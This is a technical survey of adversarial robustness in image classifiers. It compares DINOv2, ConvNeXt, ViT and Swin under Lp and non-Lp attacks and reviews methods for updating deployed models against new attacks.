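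Differences in training data complicate the comparison further. DINOv2 learned from 142 million selected images, roughly ten times as many as ImageNet-21K contains. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, show that effective robustness can mislead when models learn from different data. They compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on ImageNet, using a newer version of the CIFAR-10 test set as the harder test. On that test, the ImageNet networks scored an average of 3.9 points above what their CIFAR-10 accuracy alone predicted, but only 0.6 points above what their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet accuracy together predicted.

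The apparent robustness arose largely because CIFAR-10 accuracy understated how good the ImageNet networks were. ImageNet accuracy may understate DINOv2's general ability in the same way. Shi and colleagues studied unaltered photographs, and nobody seems to have applied their correction to UA2.

### Would a stronger attack remove the lead?

The main reason to doubt DINOv2's score is that it was measured with plain PGD. The model's accuracy under L∞ attack fell to zero when Kaufmann and colleagues replaced PGD with two parts of AutoAttack, APGD-CE and APGD-T. APGD-CE keeps PGD's loss and changes only how the step size is set, while APGD-T also uses a different loss. The table compares the model's ImageNet accuracy at three L∞ budgets with that of an L∞-trained ResNet-50.

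| Network and attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, PGD | 46.8 | 38.9 | 23.9 |
| ResNet-50, APGD-CE | 46.2 | 37.9 | 22.6 |
| ResNet-50, both APGD attacks | 43.6 | 33.8 | 18.4 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L, PGD | 16.7 | 15.3 | 14.4 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L, APGD-CE | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L, both APGD attacks | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The PGD results already looked suspicious, because quadrupling the budget halved the ResNet-50's accuracy but lowered DINOv2's by only 2.3 points. A network that really resisted small changes should still do much worse against changes four times as large. PGD more likely failed on about one image in seven for some reason unrelated to the budget.

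On ImageNet, APGD-CE removed almost all of the apparent robustness while using the same loss as PGD, so that robustness was probably due to how PGD chooses its steps. The loss mattered more on ImageNet-100. There, at the middle budget, DINOv2 kept 39.7% accuracy under PGD and 17.3% under APGD-CE, and fell to zero only when APGD-T was added.

UA2 also relies on plain PGD, so DINOv2's score may be too high for the same reason, though this is only an inference. The best indication is its accuracy against the JPEG attack, which resembles an Lp attack. DINOv2 scores 14.3%, while every other network without adversarial training in the main table scores at most 0.2%. Its score is also close to the 15.3% that vanished under AutoAttack. If DINOv2's true accuracy against JPEG were zero, its UA2 would be 25.9%, almost the same as the L∞-trained ViT-B's 25.8%.

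The overestimate could be larger. If PGD missed errors on 15.3% of images under every core attack, DINOv2's corrected UA2 would be about 12.7%. That is well below ConvNeXt-V2-L's score and below both ConvNeXt-V1 predictions, so DINOv2 would have no effective robustness.

The correction may be smaller because the core attacks take 80 to 100 steps, compared with 50 for the L∞ attack, and Kaufmann and colleagues tuned the step size of each one. Plain PGD reduces the accuracy of their ConvNeXt-V2 networks to 0.0%, so those networks show no similar warning sign. A stronger attack might also lower their UA2, but the comparison between V1 and V2 is less suspect than DINOv2's lead.

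Researchers still treat PGD results on DINOv2 as reliable evidence of robustness. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) attacked detectors of AI-generated images and found that white-box PGD succeeded at most 62% of the time against the one built on DINOv2. The paper attributes this to the stability of DINOv2's features. Until someone tries a stronger attack, PGD's weakness on the same family of networks is an equally plausible explanation. No published work appears to test DINOv2 under non-Lp attacks that search more thoroughly than plain PGD.

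Undefended pretrained networks look more robust when the attacker lacks their weights. Kaufmann and colleagues made attack images against a ResNet-50 and tested other networks on them. Mean accuracy over the core attacks was 67.7% for a small ConvNeXt-V2 and 50.4% for an L∞-trained Swin. The ConvNeXt-V2 had higher clean accuracy (82.1% against 71.1%), but it also kept a larger share of that accuracy under attack. These attacks seem to have been weaker than the usual ones, since the ResNet-50 scored 13.2% on them and 1.6% on the usual ones. When the attacker had the ConvNeXt-V2's own weights, its accuracy fell to 12.2%.

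### Thirty-six models and black-box distortions

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* covers a much wider range of pretrained networks, with training sets from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. It tests them on six kinds of image change: random shifts in colour and brightness, two families of geometric masks, objects pasted onto new backgrounds, the corruptions of ImageNet-C, and the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R. Most of these use fixed or random settings that aren't optimised against the network, although the paper calls them black-box attacks.

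Its score is the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified clean images that the network gets wrong after the change. If a network gets 80 of 100 clean images right and 20 of those 80 wrong after the change, the rate is 25%. Images it misclassified from the start don't count against it. Clean accuracy can still affect the score, though, since better classifiers may also tend to be less sensitive to distortions.

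The fits mentioned earlier treat model size and the amount of data separately, although larger networks usually train on more images. A joint fit gives

$$\text{success rate} = 137.67 - 12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters}) - 0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{training images})$$

A network with ten times as many parameters would therefore have a success rate 12.5 points lower, while ten times as much data would lower it by half a point. These estimates describe 36 existing networks that also differ in architecture and training method, so they don't predict what scaling a particular network would do.

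The choice of training images seems to matter more than their number. Attacks had the lowest success rate, 10.3%, against the largest DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million curated images. Two SigLIP models of similar size almost matched it after training on 22 billion images, about 155 times as many. But SigLIP learns from captions as well as images, so the training method could also explain the result.

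A comparison of CLIP networks of the same nominal size, ViT-L/14, comes closer to isolating the data.

| Training data | Images | Average success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP, smaller set | 400 million | 27.1 |
| MetaCLIP, full set | 2.5 billion | 24.3 |
| DFN-2B, filtered for quality | 2 billion | 24.0 |
| LAION-2B and COYO-700M, used for EVA02-L | 2 billion | 18.5 |

Using six times as much MetaCLIP data lowered the attack success rate by 2.8 points, while EVA02-L, with slightly less data than the full MetaCLIP network, had a rate 5.8 points lower still. EVA02-L also uses a modified transformer that had already been pretrained separately, so its lead can't all come from the choice of images. Filtering for quality can also reduce robustness. Under the most opaque circular mask, the DFN-2B network failed on 87.7% of images and the smaller MetaCLIP network on 83.0%. The paper suggests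 the filter may have removed pictures of partly hidden objects.

Earlier work on unaltered photographs suggests the same. Taori and colleagues trained networks on subsets of ImageNet, ranging from a half to a thirty-second of the data, and found that less data lowered accuracy but didn't change effective robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) attributes CLIP's effective robustness to the variety of its training images, and *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) also finds that changing the source of the pretraining data can improve effective robustness.

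None of this shows that large pretrained networks resist optimised attacks. Even among the fixed masks, the average hides severe failures. The masks fooled EVA02-L on 18.5% of images on average, but the most opaque circular mask, which an attacker would choose, fooled it on 69.8%. The paper leaves open whether its scaling trends hold for gradient-based attacks.

### Does self-supervised pretraining explain the gains?

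Self-supervised pretraining is an obvious candidate explanation because both DINOv2 and ConvNeXt-V2 use it. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) tested it with fewer confounding differences by comparing seven self-supervised ResNet-50s with a supervised one, all trained on the same 1.28 million ImageNet images. The attacks included ones computed for each image and "universal" ones that add the same pattern to every image.

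The benefit of self-supervision was modest and uneven. Averaged over the attacks, the supervised network had 34.5% accuracy and the best self-supervised one, MoCoV3, had 40.5%. Three of the seven self-supervised networks scored below the supervised one, including DINO, DINOv2's predecessor, at 34.2%. Çağatan and colleagues describe self-supervised networks as generally more robust because they measure the drop in accuracy relative to each network's clean accuracy, and all seven had lower clean accuracy than the supervised network.

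The advantage narrowed considerably when whole networks were fine-tuned for new tasks, and it largely disappeared in object detection and in segmentation, which labels each pixel. Self-supervision alone is therefore unlikely to explain DINOv2's lead on UA2, though these experiments didn't include the core ImageNet-UA attacks. DINOv2's larger size and selected training images are at least as plausible explanations.

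### Newer encoders and multimodal models

*DINOv3* (2025) reports large gains over DINOv2 on unfamiliar images, including 10 points on ImageNet-R and 13 on ObjectNet, a set of household objects in unusual positions and settings. DINOv3 also scores best on ImageNet-C among the networks compared. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) measures how much changes such as JPEG compression, warping and fog alter a network's features. Neither paper tests distortions optimised against the network, and nobody seems to have published a UA2 score for DINOv3.

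Size doesn't always help when the attack is optimised. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) used DINOv2 to spot defects in photographs of manufactured objects. Under L∞ attacks of 8/255, its defence worked best with the smallest of three networks, which had 22 million, 86 million and 304 million parameters. The paper suggests that deeper networks amplify small changes. This result runs against the trend among the 36 classifiers, though the task isn't classification and the test again relies on PGD.

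Recent tests of multimodal models leave the same gap. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied 133 unoptimised distortion settings to 11 models from four families, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3. Enlarging the image and warping it elastically lowered accuracy the most, by up to 34 points on one set of questions. A distortion's visible strength was a poor guide to its effect on accuracy. A strong reduction in brightness lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while mild glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels, lowered it by 8.1.

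Larger models were not reliably more robust. Qwen3-VL's accuracy fell by at most 26.3 points with 4 billion parameters, 30.2 with 8 billion and 29.4 with 30 billion, although the 30-billion version uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time. These models lose a quarter to a third of their accuracy even to distortions that no attacker has tuned.

Most tests of such models with optimised attacks have used small pixel changes, as Malik and colleagues did with LLaVA. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) compared LLaVA with Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision and found that the more accurate model isn't always the more robust one. It tentatively attributes Llama's robustness to its larger pretraining set and the way it connects images to text, but the two models differ in both respects, so the comparison can't show which matters. No one appears to have run the optimised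 snow, warping or kaleidoscope attacks against a multimodal model released in 2026.

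## Are vision transformers harder to fool than convolutional networks?

Vision transformers (ViTs) are not consistently harder to fool than convolutional networks. A ViT trained against L∞ attacks often resists L2 and L1 attacks better than a ConvNeXt of similar size, but tends to do slightly worse against L∞ attacks. For non-Lp attacks such as snow and warping, the evidence comes from a few pairs of networks that differ in more than their architecture. Changing the training recipe or the first layer often makes more difference than replacing convolutions with attention.

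### How each network reads an image

A ViT's first layer splits the picture into non-overlapping patches 16 pixels wide and turns each patch into a list of numbers by taking weighted sums of its 768 values. A ConvNeXt begins the same way, but its patches are 4 pixels wide, so a 224×224 picture has 3,136 of them instead of 196.

The networks differ more in how much of the image their early layers use at once. A ViT's attention spans the whole image from the first block. A ConvNeXt filter covers 7×7 grid positions, which is 28×28 pixels in the first block, and only deeper layers draw on a wider area. A Swin transformer also uses 4-pixel patches and limits attention to 7×7 windows, so its attention in the first block also covers 28×28 pixels.

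It isn't obvious which design should be more robust. When an attacker damages a small area of an image, a vision transformer can immediately use the rest of the image, but the damage can also spread immediately to every other patch.

### Matching the training recipes

Early comparisons disagreed. In 2021, for example, Tang and colleagues found transformers more robust than convolutional networks, while Mahmood and colleagues found no advantage. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) attribute the conflict to different attack budgets. Their benchmark, ARES-Bench, tests 55 ImageNet models over a range of budgets. Among networks without adversarial training, ViT held up best against large L∞ changes, while Swin, also a transformer, lost accuracy quickly.

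Training methods also confused the comparison, because transformers were usually trained with newer recipes. In 2021, Bai and colleagues argued that ViTs and ResNets are about equally robust when their size and training are similar. Singh and colleagues later tested a ResNet-50 and a ViT-S from that work, both trained against L∞ attacks. With matched recipes, the two had similar accuracy under L∞ attack, at 35.5% for the ResNet-50 and 36.6% for the ViT-S. But a gap remained under attacks they had not seen in training. The ResNet-50 had only 18.2% accuracy under L2 attack and 3.9% under L1, compared with 41.4% and 21.8% for the ViT-S.

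That gap comes more from the ResNet design than from convolution itself. Another research group used similar recipes to train a ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, and an XCiT-S, a transformer that includes some convolutional layers. The ConvNeXt-T came within one percentage point of the XCiT-S on both tests, scoring 45.3% to the transformer's 46.2% under L2 and 21.8% to its 22.7% under L1.

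### The first layer matters more than attention

Singh and colleagues replaced the single-step patch layer with a convolutional stem, a short stack of small, overlapping filters. The ViT stem has four 3×3 convolutions, each of which halves the grid's width and height. The output is still a 14×14 grid, but each position now depends on a 31×31-pixel area that overlaps those of its neighbours. The ConvNeXt stem has two such convolutions. The change adds 8.1% to the computation of a ViT-S and 2.9% for a ConvNeXt-T.

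Every network in the table was trained only against L∞ changes of up to 4/255 and tested with AutoAttack at the usual ImageNet budgets. The table also includes Isotropic ConvNeXt, which keeps ViT's 16-pixel patches and overall layout but uses convolutions instead of attention.

| Network | First layers | L∞ (%) | L2 (%) | L1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | Patch | 48.6 | 38.0 | 14.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | 49.5 | 48.4 | 24.5 |
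| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Patch | 44.2 | 36.6 | 14.9 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Convolutional | 45.9 | 49.2 | 27.9 |
| ViT-S | Patch | 44.0 | 37.5 | 15.1 |
| ViT-S | Convolutional | 48.1 | 50.4 | 26.7 |

The stem (the first layer) raised both L2 and L1 accuracy by 10 to 13 points in all three designs. Attention hardly mattered by comparison for these unseen attacks, since ViT-S and Isotropic ConvNeXt-S with the same kind of stem are within about a point of each other on both.

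How much the stem helps depends on the training recipe, though. The next table shows L2 accuracy as Singh and colleagues improved their recipe. Each row adds one change to the row above.

| Recipe | ConvNeXt-T, patch | ConvNeXt-T, stem | ViT-S, patch | ViT-S, stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, basic augmentation | 28.9 | 40.2 | 35.5 | 39.2 |
| Start from an ordinary trained network | 42.4 | 42.4 | 34.5 | 47.1 |
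| Add heavy augmentation | 38.1 | 47.8 | 37.3 | 47.1 |
| Train for 300 epochs instead of 50 | 38.0 | 48.4 | 37.5 | 50.4 |

With patch layers, ViT-S leads ConvNeXt-T by almost seven points in the first row, trails by eight in the second and is about level in the last. Both networks had the same recipe within each row, but the result changes between rows. Using one recipe for every architecture therefore doesn't settle which is more robust, because a recipe can suit one network better than another.

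The second row also shows no L2 benefit from the stem in ConvNeXt-T. The benefit appears when heavy augmentation lowers the patch version's accuracy and raises the stem version's. The other group's ConvNeXt-T reached 45.3% with a patch layer and lighter augmentation. Part of the ten-point gain in the final comparison therefore comes from the stem avoiding the accuracy loss that this recipe causes in the patch version.

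Singh and colleagues leave open why the stem helps. In ConvNeXt-T, overlap alone doesn't seem to be the reason. A single layer of overlapping 7×7 filters gave 38.4% accuracy under L2, compared with 38.1% for patches, while two layers of 3×3 filters gave 47.8%. Adding a second layer after the 7×7 filters didn't help either. But in ViT-S, two layers of 7×7 filters raised L2 accuracy from 37.4% to 46.2% and L1 accuracy from 16.5% to 32.3%. One speculative explanation is that the first filters have to be small relative to the patches they replace, since 7 pixels is less than half the width of a ViT patch but wider than a ConvNeXt patch. These tests covered only small networks.

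The stem also matters less in larger networks. After 50 epochs of adversarial training, it raised a ConvNeXt-B's L2 accuracy from 48.5% to 50.1% and a ViT-B's from 52.1% to 54.4%, but the ViT-B's L1 accuracy fell from 33.1% to 31.2%.

At this size, however, ViT has a clearer advantage over ConvNeXt. Singh and colleagues trained a ViT-B and a ConvNeXt-B, each with a stem, for 250 epochs. The two have almost the same number of parameters, and both started from networks trained only on ImageNet.

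| Network with stem | Clean (%) | L∞ (%) | L2 (%) | L1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 75.9 | 56.1 | 49.1 | 23.3 |
| ViT-B | 76.3 | 54.7 | 56.3 | 32.1 |

This is the best evidence that transformers resist unseen attacks better. A developer who looked only at L∞ accuracy would choose the ConvNeXt-B, which scores seven points lower than the transformer on L2 and almost nine points lower on L1. But Singh and colleagues tested only Lp attacks, and L∞ training already covers many L2 changes, so the result may not extend to attacks that warp the image or draw over it.

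### Attack by attack on ImageNet-UA

Kaufmann and colleagues tested both kinds of network against non-Lp attacks. Of the networks below, the first two had L∞ adversarial training and the last two had none.

| Attack (medium strength) | ConvNeXt-B, L∞-trained | ViT-B, L∞-trained | ConvNeXt-V2-L | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 39.0 | 52.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Elastic | 23.8 | 26.3 | 39.1 | 31.4 |
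| Wood | 47.9 | 47.2 | 34.4 | 24.6 |
| Glitch | 12.9 | 13.8 | 21.4 | 16.2 |
| Kaleidoscope | 2.5 | 8.1 | 16.1 | 6.0 |
| Pixel | 9.7 | 11.9 | 15.5 | 6.9 |
| Snow | 30.2 | 27.1 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Gabor | 12.8 | 19.5 | 23.1 | 32.0 |
| **UA2** | **22.3** | **25.8** | **19.2** | **15.2** |

The L∞-trained ViT-B leads the ConvNeXt-B by 3.5 points on average, although the two models are within a point of each other on both clean and L∞ accuracy. Without JPEG, the lead falls to two points. The JPEG transform roughly preserves L2 length, so ViT-B's lead on JPEG may be the same advantage it showed under L2 attacks in Singh and colleagues' tests. ViT-B is also clearly better on Gabor and kaleidoscope, while ConvNeXt-B is three points better on snow.

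Architecture may not cause these differences. Kaufmann and colleagues don't say who trained the two networks or with what recipe, and they give the ConvNeXt-B's training budget inconsistently. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, a change of stem or starting weights could shift the L2 accuracy of the same basic network by ten points or more. A similar difference between these two networks could explain much of the 13.6-point gap on JPEG.

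Without adversarial training, the convolutional ConvNeXt-V2-L leads the transformer Swin-B by five to ten points on five attacks, is about level with it on JPEG and snow, and trails it by nine points on Gabor. But ConvNeXt-V2-L has more than twice as many parameters and had self-supervised pretraining followed by training on a larger version of ImageNet.

Swin-B probably had extra data too, although Kaufmann and colleagues label it as trained on ordinary ImageNet. Its clean accuracy of 85.3% is close to the 85.1% that Liu and colleagues measured for a Swin-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and higher than the 83.4% they measured for one without that pretraining.

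Most of ConvNeXt's lead disappears when models of equal size are compared. ConvNeXt-V2 with 89 million parameters has a UA2 of 14.9%, almost the same as Swin-B's 15.2%, while the older ConvNeXt-V1 of the same size scores 9.7%. Whether Swin-B looks more robust than convolutional networks therefore depends on which version of ConvNeXt it is compared with.

Gabor is the only attack on which the transformer is clearly ahead in both pairs. In a third, smaller pair, the convolutional network is ahead, with 34.2% for a ConvNeXt-V2-T and 23.1% for a ViT-S. This comparison comes from Kaufmann and colleagues' separate test of black-box transfer, whose attacks seem to have been weaker than usual, as noted earlier. It is too weak as evidence to overturn the pattern in the first two pairs, though two uncontrolled pairs are too few to establish that pattern.

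The same transfer test gives mixed results for attackers who don't have the target's weights. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary transformers were generally harder to fool than ordinary convolutional networks with attack images made against other networks. Kaufmann and colleagues' results roughly agree for L∞ images made against a ResNet-50, where the ViT-S kept 93% of its clean accuracy and the ConvNeXt-V2-T kept 91%. Under the eight core attacks, however, the ViT-S kept 76% and the ConvNeXt-V2-T 82%.

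### Does the gap survive in broader comparisons?

ARES-Bench includes four families that Liu and colleagues trained against L∞ changes of 4/255 with three-step PGD. At the base size, with about 84 million parameters each, accuracy under AutoAttack was 57.3% for Swin, 56.8% for ConvNeXt and 49.7% for ViT. Swin led ConvNeXt by 1.3 points at the small size and 2.2 at the large size. The test used 1,000 images, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 1.6 points, so Swin's leads over ConvNeXt at the small and base sizes could be chance.

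Liu and colleagues say in their introduction that adversarial training works much better on transformers than on convolutional networks. Their full results support a weaker claim, which they also make, that the convolutional ConvNeXt is only slightly worse than the best transformers. ConvNeXt-B beats ViT-B by seven points, a much larger gap than the one between ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B.

Changes to the training recipe again had a larger effect than the choice between the leading architectures. Liu and colleagues raised a Swin-S from 48.7% to 55.6% by augmenting the data, softening the training labels and averaging the network's weights. Most of the gain came from Mixup, a form of data augmentation. They also found that adversarial training reduced how much fine detail networks in every family needed to classify images correctly, and that the adversarially trained base versions of ConvNeXt, ViT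 and Swin needed similar amounts.

Singh and colleagues ran L2 and L1 attacks on the Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B models from Liu and colleagues' study. Swin-B scored 47.9% against the L2 attack and 23.9% against the L1 attack, while ConvNeXt-B scored 44.7% and 21.2%. The transformer led by about three points on each unseen attack. Among the models Singh and colleagues trained themselves, ViT-B led ConvNeXt-B by more than twice as much.

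Convolutional networks did better in a larger comparison from 2025. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* compared 40 fine-tuned networks, and a ConvNeXt-B ranked first overall, averaging 66% accuracy across clean images, three kinds of Lp attack and random corruptions. The highest-ranked network that used only attention came sixth. A convolutional network was also best on each of the six small datasets.

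The individual results favor convolution less clearly. The study includes a ConvNeXt-B and a Swin-B, both pretrained with supervision on ImageNet-22K and then on ordinary ImageNet. With TRADES fine-tuning, the ConvNeXt-B ranked slightly higher on the study's points score, but the Swin-B had higher average accuracy (60.2% against 56.7%). A ViT-B with similar pretraining averaged only 25.9%. The accuracy gap between the two transformers was therefore about 34 percentage points, much larger than the gap of less than four between the Swin-B and the ConvNeXt-B.

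ViT may have done badly because the datasets were small, with about 1,000 to 7,000 training images each. Each network also got the same amount of computation for tuning its settings, which could disadvantage networks that are harder to tune.

The winner also depends on how much of the network the developer retrains. When only the final classification layer was trained, an adversarially pretrained small transformer ranked first. When the whole network was trained, Singh and colleagues' adversarially pretrained ConvNeXt-B averaged 55.4% with TRADES, and their ViT-B averaged 30.9%. The ViT-B's advantage on unseen Lp attacks on ImageNet therefore does not guarantee an advantage after fine-tuning on a small dataset.

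### Could block-shaped attacks line up with the patches?

Several ImageNet-UA attacks change an image in blocks. The JPEG attack alters wave patterns within blocks that are normally 8×8 pixels, the pixel attack blurs square blocks, and Klotski, one of the eleven extra attacks, slides whole blocks. ViT also divides the image into blocks, called patches, which might make these attacks more or less effective against it.

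Four JPEG blocks fit exactly into one 16×16 ViT patch, so changing one block affects only one patch at the first layer. In a ConvNeXt with a patch layer, the same block covers four patches. How this difference affects robustness is speculation. Confining the change to one patch might help a ViT, because attention could give that patch less weight. It might also help the attacker, who could disrupt one patch without having to change its neighbours consistently.

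The scores don't show whether vision transformers are harder to fool than convolutional networks. The L∞-trained ViT-B is 13.6 points better than the ConvNeXt-B on JPEG, but their different resistance to L2 attacks could explain that result. On the pixel attack, the ViT-B is only 2.2 points better. Swin-B and ConvNeXt-V2-L differ by almost nine points on the pixel attack, and patch size can't explain that gap because both use 4-pixel patches.

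There seems to be no published test of this idea, but it would be simple to run one. A researcher could move the JPEG grid four pixels sideways and down, so that some blocks cross the borders of ViT patches, and then optimise the attack again. If alignment matters, accuracy should change more for a ViT with a patch layer than for one with a convolutional stem, whose overlapping filters have no sharp borders.

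## Can a deployed robust classifier be updated when a new attack appears?

A few hours of further training can make a deployed classifier considerably more robust to a new attack. But training only on the new attack can make the classifier lose most of its robustness to the old ones. Retraining from scratch on every known attack avoids this but takes much longer. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*, needed about 13.5 hours for one epoch (one pass through the training data) of robust training on ImageNet. At that speed, 100 epochs would take eight weeks.

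Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that developers should plan for updates, because no single model is likely to resist every attack that people will invent. They propose two limits on the error rate. The higher limit applies while the developer doesn't know about an attack and for a short grace period after the developer learns of it. The lower limit applies once the grace period ends. For example, a company might accept 60% errors under attack during the first week and 45% after that.

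### From one Lp norm to several

Croce and Hein start with a network that resists attacks in one Lp norm and fine-tune it to resist L1, L2 and L∞ attacks. Their method, E-AT, trains only on L1 and L∞ attacks. A flat decision boundary that misses both the L1 ball and the L∞ ball also misses every line segment between them. The region covered by these segments contains an L2 ball with a radius of about √(ε₁ε∞). Their ImageNet budgets of 255 for L1 and 4/255 for L∞ give a radius of 2, which is also their L2 budget. Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, but their L2 robustness in tests on CIFAR-10 was close to what this argument predicts.

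Each batch of images uses one of the two attacks, and the attack that causes more errors gets more batches. If the network misclassifies 60% of images under L1 and 40% under L∞, it trains on L1 attacks in about three batches out of five.

E-AT took three epochs on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. The table shows accuracy before and after fine-tuning for three ImageNet networks, a ResNet-50 and two small transformers. All three had been trained only against L∞ attacks. The L1 budget is more than three times the 75 that Singh and colleagues use.

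| Network | Clean (%) | L∞ (%) | L2 (%) | L1 (%) | Union (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62.9 → 58.0 | 29.8 → 27.3 | 17.7 → 41.1 | 0.0 → 24.0 | 0.0 → 21.7 |
| DeiT-S | 66.4 → 62.6 | 35.6 → 32.2 | 40.1 → 46.1 | 3.1 → 24.8 | 3.1 → 23.6 |
| XCiT-S | 72.8 → 68.0 | 41.7 → 36.4 | 45.3 → 51.3 | 2.7 → 28.4 | 2.7 → 26.7 |

The method also worked on a much larger network, a WideResNet-70-16 trained on CIFAR-10. Its union accuracy rose from 8.1% to 51.2%, while its L∞ accuracy fell from 65.6% to 54.3%.

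Fine-tuning a robust classifier on a new attack reduces its robustness to the old one less if the old attack stays in the training mix. When Croce and Hein fine-tuned the XCiT-S on L1 attacks alone, its L1 accuracy reached 33.9%, but its L∞ accuracy fell to 25.2%. With E-AT, which also trains on L∞ attacks, L1 accuracy was 5.5 points lower and L∞ accuracy was 11 points higher. The network also has to be robust before fine-tuning. An undefended CIFAR-10 network ended up with much lower clean and union accuracy after the same fine-tuning.

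Training for robustness to several norms also helps somewhat against attacks outside those norms. Croce and Hein trained CIFAR-10 networks from scratch and tested them on eight unseen attacks, including patches, fog, snow and warping. Networks trained with E-AT averaged 40.4% accuracy, compared with 30.5% for those trained only against L∞ attacks.

### Continual robust training

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to warps and colour changes that arrive one after another. It works in two stages:

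1. Before release, the developer adversarially trains the network for 100 epochs on the attack they know.
2. Each time a new attack becomes known, the developer adds it to the list and fine-tunes the current network for 10 epochs.

The developer has to decide which attacks to use in the second stage. The simplest choice is to use only the newest attack. Another is the maximum strategy described earlier, which trains on the highest-loss attack for each image and takes longer as the number of attacks grows. The third is to pick one attack per batch, with probability proportional to its error rate, as E-AT does.

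Both stages can include a regulariser, an extra term in the training loss:

$$R(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\;\max_{x' \in C(x_i)} \lVert h(x') - h(x_i)\rVert_2$$

Here h(x) is the network's list of raw class scores, and C(x) is the set of images the attack may make from x. The term penalises the furthest that the attack can move the scores away from those of the clean image. (Variation regularisation instead compares two attacked copies with each other, and its penalty is always between one and two times this one.)

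The reason for the penalty is a bound on how much the network's losses under two attacks can differ. Let d₁(x) and d₂(x) be the furthest that each attack can move the scores for image x. With high probability,

$$L_1 - L_2 \;\le\; M\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(d_1(x_i) + d_2(x_i)\bigr) + D$$

M limits how fast the loss can change with the scores. D allows for sampling error and shrinks as the number of images n grows. If one attack can move an image's scores by up to 3 and the other by up to 2, the scores of the two attacked images are at most 5 apart, so their losses differ by at most 5M. A similar bound holds for the features just before the network's last layer.

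This bound, unlike the one behind variation regularisation, holds even if the new attack can't do everything the old attack could. But before the new attack appears, the developer can reduce only d₁, and whether d₂ shrinks with it has to be tested experimentally. The bound also limits only the difference between the two losses, so both could still be high.

### How much does the network forget?

In the main experiment, a WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 first learned to resist L2 attacks, then StAdv's warps, then L∞ attacks and finally ReColorAdv. The table shows its accuracy under StAdv through the three updates. It also shows final clean accuracy and final union accuracy, which covers all four attacks.

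| Fine-tuning | StAdv after update 1 | After update 2 | After update 3 | Clean | Union | Hours for last update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 54.5 | 11.2 | 3.9 | 90.4 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| One attack per batch | 54.3 | 48.1 | 44.8 | 86.6 | 29.4 | 2.3 |
| One attack per batch, regularised | 65.1 | 61.6 | 58.5 | 87.6 | 34.9 | 3.4 |
| Highest loss | 58.7 | 56.7 | 57.5 | 83.6 | 36.0 | 8.5 |
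| Retraining from scratch, highest loss | – | – | 52.3 | 84.3 | 37.4 | 61.1 |

When each update trained on only the newest attack, the network lost almost all the robustness to warps it had gained. The final average accuracy over the four attacks, 42.3%, does not reveal this loss. L2 accuracy fell from 69.7% to 45.5% after the StAdv update, then returned to 70.5% after the L∞ update, probably because L∞ and L2 attacks produce many similar images.

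The regularised version took 26.9 hours in total, less than half as long as retraining from scratch. Highest-loss fine-tuning without the regulariser took 26.8 hours and reached a slightly higher union accuracy. By these figures, the regulariser doesn't reduce total computation. It shifts more of the training to before release, so the last update takes 3.4 hours instead of 8.5, and it leaves clean accuracy four points higher. However, the paper's appendix gives a shorter time for the regularised first training, which would lower the 26.9-hour total to 20.8.

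The advantage over retraining doesn't hold on every dataset. The next table gives the final union accuracy for two sequences. The second sequence is L∞, StAdv, ReColorAdv, then L2.

| Dataset and first attack | One attack per batch | Same, regularised | Highest loss | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 29.4 | 34.9 | 36.0 | 37.4 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 37.2 | 38.2 | 41.5 | 37.4 |
| ImageNette, L2 | 36.3 | 42.6 | 41.4 | 55.3 |
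| ImageNette, L∞ | 50.6 | 52.0 | 54.2 | 55.3 |
| CIFAR-100, L2 | 10.6 | 8.1 | 14.6 | 18.7 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ | 15.8 | 16.0 | 18.6 | 19.2 |

The sequence that began with L∞ gave better results for every dataset and every kind of fine-tuning, and the improvement was usually larger than the one from adding the regulariser. The later attacks also came in a different order, so the first attack may not fully explain the difference. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues leave open which attack should come first. They didn't test full ImageNet, and Croce and Hein's ImageNet updates covered only Lp attacks, so neither study shows how well a full-ImageNet classifier could learn to resist snow or warping after release.

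### Attacks the first model has not seen

Until the update arrives, users depend on the first model's robustness to the new attack. The team therefore took CIFAR-10 networks trained on a single attack and tested them against eleven others, including the eight core ImageNet-UA attacks.

| Attack | L2-trained | L2, regularised | L∞-trained | L∞, regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StAdv | 0.8 | 17.4 | 6.3 | 19.5 |
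| ReColorAdv | 33.7 | 51.0 | 56.3 | 61.0 |
| Pixel | 15.0 | 22.5 | 20.6 | 22.8 |
| Snow | 24.6 | 28.7 | 36.8 | 37.9 |
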